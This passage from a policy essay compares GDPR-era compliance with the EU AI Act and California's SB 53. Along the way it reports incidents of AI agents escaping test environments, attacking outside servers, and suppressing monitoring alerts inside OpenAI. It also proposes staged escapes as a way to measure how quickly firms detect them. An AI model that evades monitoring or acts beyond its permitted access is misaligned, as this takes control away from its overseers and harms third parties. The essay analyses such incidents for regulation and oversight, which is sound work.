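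On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had announced no investigation.

The Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers pointed out in October that both escapes happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Neither argument is clearly right. The exemption exists so that laboratories can experiment freely, and nobody had planned for these tests to take place on other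 companies' computers. But real-world testing usually means a trial that the developer chose to run, so an accident is an odd example of it.

If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules would be weakest at a dangerous stage. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from its models while training and experimenting with them. Developers would also have a reason to keep dangerous models in internal use for longer. Withholding a model from the EU, as firms have done with other products, would not protect Europeans, because an escaped agent can attack a server in Paris from a laboratory in San Francisco.

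SB 53's text has no such gap, because it requires developers' frameworks to cover internal use of their models. Yet when California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the title page of its complaint listed the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53. The unfair competition law forbids any unlawful business practice, so the state could raise a breach of SB 53 in the case. The older laws have practical advantages. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and either order would matter far more to the company than a $1 million penalty under SB 53.

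The suit also covers promises that SB 53 may not. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested its models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. A voluntary commitment can therefore become enforceable if customers were entitled to believe it. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

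Some of the evidence in the suit comes from OpenAI itself. Attorney General Rob Bonta cited the company's October report that agents working inside it had managed to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research paper that found more capable models harder to supervise. Using such admissions is legitimate, but a rival's lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer. A law meant to encourage candour could protect prompt disclosures from some penalties and punish concealment heavily.

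### What the laws changed

Twelve companies had written safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the laws did not create them. The clearest products of the law are the separate compliance documents, which so far have made little visible difference to how anyone trains or tests a model. These documents would count as compliance theater if they don't make the firms' conduct safer. Outsiders can't yet tell whether they do, because the voluntary frameworks are in effect at the same time.

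Legal pressure has produced information about failures in testing. OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure came from an investigation backed by subpoenas, not from a published framework, and became public through the lawsuit. Fifteen American states had jointly demanded answers from the company in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. California still accuses OpenAI of withholding the details of most incidents.

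The firms themselves took the most burdensome precautions. On 7 August OpenAI paused work on its unreleased model Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its voluntary framework. It moved the model into isolated testing and committed to outside evaluation (Goryachev 2026, *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*). The model was on sale about a month later. No law required the pause, but it came seventeen days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, when lawsuits were an obvious danger.

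Anthropic's delay looks more like a free choice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. None of the three laws requires it, though the Commission was assessing Anthropic's answers at the time, and a company facing a possible investigation benefits from looking careful. The delay shows a change in conduct, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

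Crediting a law with a precaution would call for evidence that firms subject to the duty adopted the precaution soon after the duty began and that other firms did not. The natural test would compare developers just above and just below SB 53's size limit. It would not have much statistical power, because there are about a dozen relevant companies and many of them are also subject to EU law.

### Measuring a fall in risk

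The catastrophes that SB 53 targets are too rare for us to judge the law by counting them. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of one is 2% a year and that the law halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from 82% to 90%, so ten such years would be very weak evidence that the law had worked.

Smaller incidents are common enough to measure, as OpenAI's 80 losses of control show, but the count alone can mislead. If a firm records 80 incidents over 8 million hours of agent use one year and 160 over 64 million hours the next, the rate has fallen by three-quarters, but the public faces twice as many incidents. Regulators would need both the count and the rate. They would also need a fixed definition of an incident, since a company that improves its monitoring will find more of them. Breach reports are a poor measure of the GDPR's effect for the same reason.

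The time a firm takes to notice an escape is a better measure. OpenAI did poorly on it in July, when the victim had to tell the company about the escape. Outside testers could measure this by staging escapes without warning the monitoring team. If the team caught 40 of 100 staged escapes within an hour this year and 90 of 100 next year, against testers at least as skilled, a real escape would probably do less damage. The test would not rely on the firm to report its own failures. A scripted program could play the escaping agent, so it would not matter whether the firm's models can recognise a test.

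The AI Office's questions about external evaluation and secure test environments are close to this. A firm could answer them with a policy document, as websites answered cookie law with banners, or with detection times measured by an outsider. If every developer took the same test and the times were published, firms would also gain less from a vague framework, because their results would no longer depend on what they had promised.

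## Does the inference from privacy law to AI law hold?

AI duties have left little record yet, so anyone who wants to forecast firms' responses has to reason from older law. The argument from privacy law has four premises:

1. Privacy law caused the behaviour that researchers recorded.
2. That behaviour depended on general features of a duty: whether a firm can pass the burden to users, whether the regulator can see the result, what triggers liability, how much profit is at stake, and how likely a sanction is.
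3. AI duties share those features.
4. AI firms face similar payoffs.

If all four hold, AI firms should respond much as websites, newspapers and app developers did.

Regulators and company lawyers already reason from privacy law to AI law. Cian O'Brien, a deputy commissioner at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, said in June that regulators and companies should draw on eight years of GDPR enforcement when they apply the AI Act, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *AI Act alignment will require lessons learned from GDPR, Irish regulator says*. Many corporate legal teams are reusing the procedures they built for the GDPR, according to Bloomberg Government's *Europe’s Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI* (2025). This reuse is some evidence for the inference, because the same departments will often respond to the AI Act with the forms they used for the GDPR.

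### Separating the law from the platforms

Researchers can easily mistake the effect of a company's decision for the effect of a law. Janßen and colleagues attributed the exit of about a third of Google Play's apps to the GDPR, but Google's own removal of apps explains much of it better. A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) adds that downloads rose by about 16% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. That rise is consistent with the disappearance of apps that nobody used, but hard to reconcile with a law that wrecked the app market.

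CNIL, the French privacy regulator, described the general problem in *GDPR* (2025), a paper for a conference of economists. A sound estimate needs a comparison group that the law did not affect, but the GDPR changed the conduct of many firms outside Europe. It is also often impossible to separate the law's effects from those of large companies acting on its behalf. CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in doubting studies that blame the law. But the same doubt applies to its own apparent success with refusal buttons in France, because Google was introducing a new banner at about the same time.

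Researchers could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose that 3,000 small hiring tools run on one developer's model, and that the developer bans hiring uses in December 2027. If 1,000 of the tools close, a count of closures would seem to show that a third of the market had left because of the AI Act, when a single company had made the decision. The Oxford reply asked platforms to publish figures on the apps they remove, and AI developers could publish figures on the customers they cut off.

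Some responses can be attributed to privacy law without a comparison group. If an American newspaper's site opens normally in Canada but shows Europeans a notice citing the GDPR, the GDPR is clearly the cause. YouTube changed how it handled children's videos after a settlement that required some of the changes, and researchers could compare children's channels with others on the site. The privacy record is therefore good evidence of which responses occurred, but much weaker evidence of how many firms chose each one and what it cost.

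### What the record leaves out

The best evidence that the features of a legal duty affect how firms respond comes from firms that faced the same law in different positions, such as children's websites and general-audience sites under COPPA, or news sites with few European readers and those with many under the GDPR.

But researchers studied what they could see. Anyone with a browser can spot a misleading banner, but few people outside a company can check whether it encrypts its customer records. If 1,000 firms each changed their banner and their security, and 20% of the banner changes and 60% of the security changes were real improvements, a study of banners would find a 20% success rate, although the rate for both together would be 40%. CNIL's *The economic impact of GDPR, 5 years on* makes a similar point about economic studies, which concentrate on online advertising and marketing and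 contain little about benefits such as better IT security, because these are harder to observe.

CNIL has estimated one of the hidden benefits, calculating that the GDPR's duty to report data breaches had prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in cybercrime losses, according to GRC Report's *GDPR's Quiet Cybersecurity Payoff*. The fall in European firms' stored data came to light only because a cloud provider's records were available. Failures can be just as hidden, though, and researchers needed special software to catch websites that ignored refusals.

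The breach estimate also suggests that the premise should account for how much of a firm's profit comes from the harm itself. A breach is an accident that costs a company money, and about 82% of the savings went to the firms themselves. Tracking, however, was how many websites made money. In the payoff formula, better security adds to C, the cost of the measure, but earns some of it back, while giving up tracking adds to G, the profit given up, every year. A vendor of hiring software earns little or nothing from bias as such. It may still skimp on testing, but it has less to lose from a real fix than a website that depends on targeted advertising. A companion app that profits from long emotional conversations is much more like the website.

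### Duties that no user can click away

The most common tactic in the privacy record, steering people towards consent, has no counterpart in the AI Act's high-risk duties. A website can lawfully track visitors once they agree, so it has every reason to keep asking, but a job applicant's consent does not release a vendor from its duty to check its training data. Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, a student paper from Stanford, attributes this difference to the type of law. The GDPR protects individual rights in personal data, while the AI Act is a product-safety law.

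| Duty | Can the firm shift the burden to the person protected? | What outsiders can see | What a regulator must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie consent | Yes, with a click | The banner and most of the tracking | Tracking without valid consent |
| COPPA for general-audience sites | Partly, by asking for a birth date | The sign-up page | That the service knew it had a child's data |
| Marks on AI content (Article 50) | No, though users must notice any label | Marks in images, and in text if there is a public detector | A mark that was missing or worse than technology allowed |
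| High-risk duties on hiring software | No, though some may pass to the employer | Mainly an entry in a public database | Inadequate testing, data or oversight |
| Safety duties on frontier developers | No | Published frameworks and summaries | Poor risk management, or a broken promise in the firm's own framework |

A firm that cannot shift the burden to users can shift it to its customers by describing the product's purpose narrowly, or it can meet the duty with paperwork. The table suggests that firms will be more tempted to rely on paperwork under the AI Act than under cookie law, because outsiders can see little besides the paperwork.

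Violations may also be harder to prove under AI law than under privacy law. Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024), in *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, argue that an authority can penalise an AI developer under the GDPR by showing only that the developer trained on personal information without an adequate legal basis. Under the draft AI Act they studied, it was much less clear what would prove that a developer had done too little to reduce its model's risks. They expected regulators to fall back on the GDPR, which could leave the AI Act largely symbolic.

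That forecast looks reasonable so far. European regulators have mostly used data protection law to make AI companies change their conduct, and California sued OpenAI under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. But the AI Office has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months, and the code of practice now includes criteria that the draft lacked. GDPR enforcement also started slowly. European authorities issued about €73 million in fines in 2019, according to *GDPR at 10*, and Wolff and colleagues put the total above €4 billion by June 2023. Anyone who had judged the law by its early fines would have badly underestimated it, even after accounting for how few of the largest fines companies have paid.

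AI also changes faster than the technology that cookie law covered. A cookie banner in 2024 did much the same thing as one in 2018. G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, argues that the GDPR's rules on lawful processing, accuracy and erasure are difficult or impossible to apply to generative AI, and that broad laws based on principles can quickly become inadequate. The AI Act had this problem before it became law. In early 2023, one of its lead negotiators in the European Parliament did not expect it to cover generative AI in any depth, but within months of ChatGPT's success Parliament had added duties for the models behind such products. A firm facing a rule that may soon be outdated or rewritten has more reason to wait before complying than a website owner had under cookie law.

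### National regulators and the AI Office

The two laws also differ in who enforces them. Between May 2018 and May 2021, authorities imposed 2,208 fines under the GDPR, just over half of them in Germany, Spain and Italy. Zhou notes that seven authorities imposed fewer than ten each, including those of Ireland and Luxembourg, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. The authorities also disagreed about the law. Ireland provisionally accepted Meta's argument that users had agreed to behavioural advertising by accepting its terms of service. Other authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board overruled Ireland, and Meta's fines came to €390 million. According to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association*, a campaign group calculated that the board had overturned 75% of Ireland's decisions in European cases.

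Most of the AI Act also relies on national authorities. Spain has created a single one, while Finland proposed spreading the work among ten existing agencies. The Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's lead authority, so a vendor selling hiring software in several countries may have to deal with the authorities in each. Zhou expects the inconsistency to recur under the AI Act, and the privacy record is good reason to agree.

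The AI Office has exclusive powers over general-purpose models, and Zhou expects this to remove the inconsistency. Her argument covers more products now that the 2026 amendment has widened the office's powers. A developer can no longer gain much by choosing a sympathetic country for its European headquarters.

Central enforcement has a drawback that is easy to miss when it is compared only with slow Irish cases. If the AI Office hesitates over a model, no national authority can enforce the Act's rules on it instead. Two of the most effective interventions in the privacy record, Italy's ban on ChatGPT and France's order to Google over its cookie banner, came from national authorities acting without waiting for a lead authority. The GDPR also requires data protection authorities to be independent of governments, whereas the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which handles trade talks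 with the United States. National authorities can still use the GDPR against a chatbot, though cases against OpenAI will now mostly go to the Irish authority.

The AI Act should make better use of inspectors' time than the GDPR. Zhou gives the example of a data protection authority that had to deal with a bank's failure to erase a customer's wrong phone number. Authorities under the AI Act can concentrate on the riskiest systems, but they will spend some of the time saved deciding which systems those are. For instance, it is unclear whether an AI medical device counts as on the market during a clinical trial.

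### Millions of websites, a dozen developers

There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so a single chief executive can change a forecast in a way that one eccentric owner among millions of websites can't. Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice and Anthropic's voluntary delay to a training run suggest as much. Even a correct forecast that most developers will comply would be little help to a regulator if the developer that doesn't comply has the most dangerous model.

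By June 2023, Meta, Google and Amazon had received 86% of all GDPR fines by value. The largest, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was less than 1% of its revenue that year, and Zhou wonders whether such fines have become an entry fee for operating in the EU. These cases are a fair precedent for how the wealthiest AI developers might regard a fine, but they are less useful for predicting the chance of getting one, because no privacy authority could inspect every website, while the AI Office could examine every frontier developer each year. How much this raises p, the probability of a penalty, depends on whether its staff can distinguish developers with good safety practices from those that only have good safety documents.

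GDPR compliance can be very expensive even where enforcement is weak, although CNIL argues that these two common complaints cannot both be true in the same country at the same time. Surveys cited by ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* put typical compliance costs between $1.7 million for smaller firms and $70 million for large ones. A company can spend that on lawyers, registers and training while its website tracks people as before. Cautious firms may also overspend while others ignore the law. Large budgets for AI compliance will therefore be poor evidence of safety.

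The biggest difference is how often the harms occur. A website that ignores users' refusals of consent does so thousands of times a day, and a researcher can catch it in an afternoon. The disasters that frontier AI laws aim to prevent may never happen, even at a careless company. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with real precautions has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and one with only paperwork has a 1% chance. If an observer initially thinks a firm is equally likely to be either kind, five years without a disaster would raise the estimated chance that it is careful from 50% to only 51%.

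The careless firm learns just as little from its own experience, and it saves money every year. Fines don't fix this either, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a developer is worth 100, a disaster would cost the public 10,000, and real precautions cut the yearly risk of disaster by 0.9 percentage points, those precautions are worth 90 a year to the public but only 0.9 to the firm. Cookie law never had a gap like that, so on this point privacy law probably gives too hopeful a picture of what firms will do voluntarily.

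State attorneys general pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without waiting for a catastrophe. The comparison with privacy law therefore works better for frequent failures, such as security lapses, than for the rare ones that matter most.

### Cars, crops and factory inspections

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) look outside privacy law for a model of AI regulation. They think fixed rules ("guardrails") are unrealistic for AI and prefer management-based regulation, which requires each firm to identify and control its own hazards. Food factories already work under such rules. Frontier developers in effect do too, through their safety frameworks, and the high-risk duties on hiring software have much in common with management-based rules.

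In the workplace-safety research that Scholz reviewed, inspections drew managers' attention to hazards worth fixing. That research is probably a better guide to such duties than cookie banners are, because an escaped agent costs a developer money, just as an accident costs a factory money. The comparison is weaker where a hazard is so rare that managers have not encountered it, or where leaving it unfixed lets a developer release a product before a rival does.

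Car makers offer a closer precedent than privacy law for the AI Act's risk classes. Chrysler's mini-cruiser, one of the examples in Yew and colleagues, qualified as a light truck. Light trucks faced an import tax, so Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats and seatbelts to turn them back into trucks. A developer could similarly change how it describes a model to suit each authority.

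The selection problem with cookie banners is worse for cases like this. Yew and colleagues were looking for examples of avoision, so they had no reason to include car makers that simply met the standard. The examples show that firms will redesign a product to change its legal category when the saving is large enough, but not how often they do. Judges can also reject such attempts, as they have when American companies tried to use patent law's exemption for experiments to cover commercial work.

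### How forecasts about the GDPR turned out

People also made confident predictions before the GDPR, and enough time has passed to check some of them. *The Economic Importance of Getting Data Protection Right* (Bauer, Erixon and colleagues, 2013), a study for the US Chamber of Commerce, used a standard model of world trade to estimate that the law could shrink the EU's economy by 0.8% to 1.3%, or by up to 3.9% if it included a right to have personal data deleted.

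Those figures assumed that companies would lose the main legal tools for sending data abroad, such as model contracts. The final law kept model contracts, so the forecast was never properly tested. The right to deletion, which some experts had called technically impossible, is in force. CNIL considers the law's effect on GDP impossible to measure convincingly so far. The European Commission's forecast of €2.3 billion a year in benefits is no better supported. In 2023 a member of the European Parliament asked the Commission what the benefits had been (Körner, *Benefits of the GDPR*). The Commission had expected savings from letting a company deal with one authority instead of many, but years of disputes between authorities must have reduced those savings.

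Forecasts of the effects on individual firms were more accurate about direction than size. *The Impact of the Data Protection Regulation in the E.U.* (Christensen, Colciago and colleagues, 2013) predicted significant costs for small firms that rely on information, and later research found that the GDPR raised the cost of data more for smaller firms. Around the time the law took effect, 52% of companies surveyed at an industry event expected it to hurt their revenues, according to Digiday's *Companies monitor revenues and user opt-ins post-GDPR*. A 2024 study cited by CNIL found that European technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% but their sales did not fall.

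The advertising industry misjudged how its own members would behave. In a survey of 305 people at publishers, brands and advertising technology firms, only 23% thought users would agree to tracking by the site they were visiting, and 3% thought they would agree to tracking by third parties (Digiday's *European consumers’ attitudes toward data privacy, in 5 charts*). These predictions were roughly right for consent forms whose boxes start empty, where few users accept everything, but many websites ticked the boxes in advance.

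Formal compliance, on the other hand, grew far more than expected. Some organisations must appoint a data protection officer, and in 2016 IAPP's *Study*, from the privacy profession's main association, estimated that Europe would need at least 28,000 of them. A year after the law took effect, about 500,000 organisations had registered one, according to IAPP's *Study* (2019). The figures are not quite comparable, because one officer can serve many organisations. For the same reason, the larger figure is weak evidence of how well data is protected.

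On the day the GDPR took effect, IAPP's *Predictions for the year in GDPR* published practitioners' guesses about enforcement. Brian Clayton of Conduent, a business services company, expected regulators to be overwhelmed. Fennessy reported in *GDPR at One Year* that they received more than 144,000 complaints and 89,000 breach notifications in the first year. Christin McMeley, a lawyer, did not think the first cases would involve the biggest technology companies, because they would fight back and prolong the proceedings. But a single case against Google accounted for about €50 million of the first year's €56 million in fines, according to the blog Truth on the Market, a critic of the law. The Irish appeals have shown that she was right to expect these companies to fight back.

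Estimates of what the AI Act will cost are forecasts, like those of 2013, because its heaviest duties have not yet taken effect and legislators have already rewritten parts of it.
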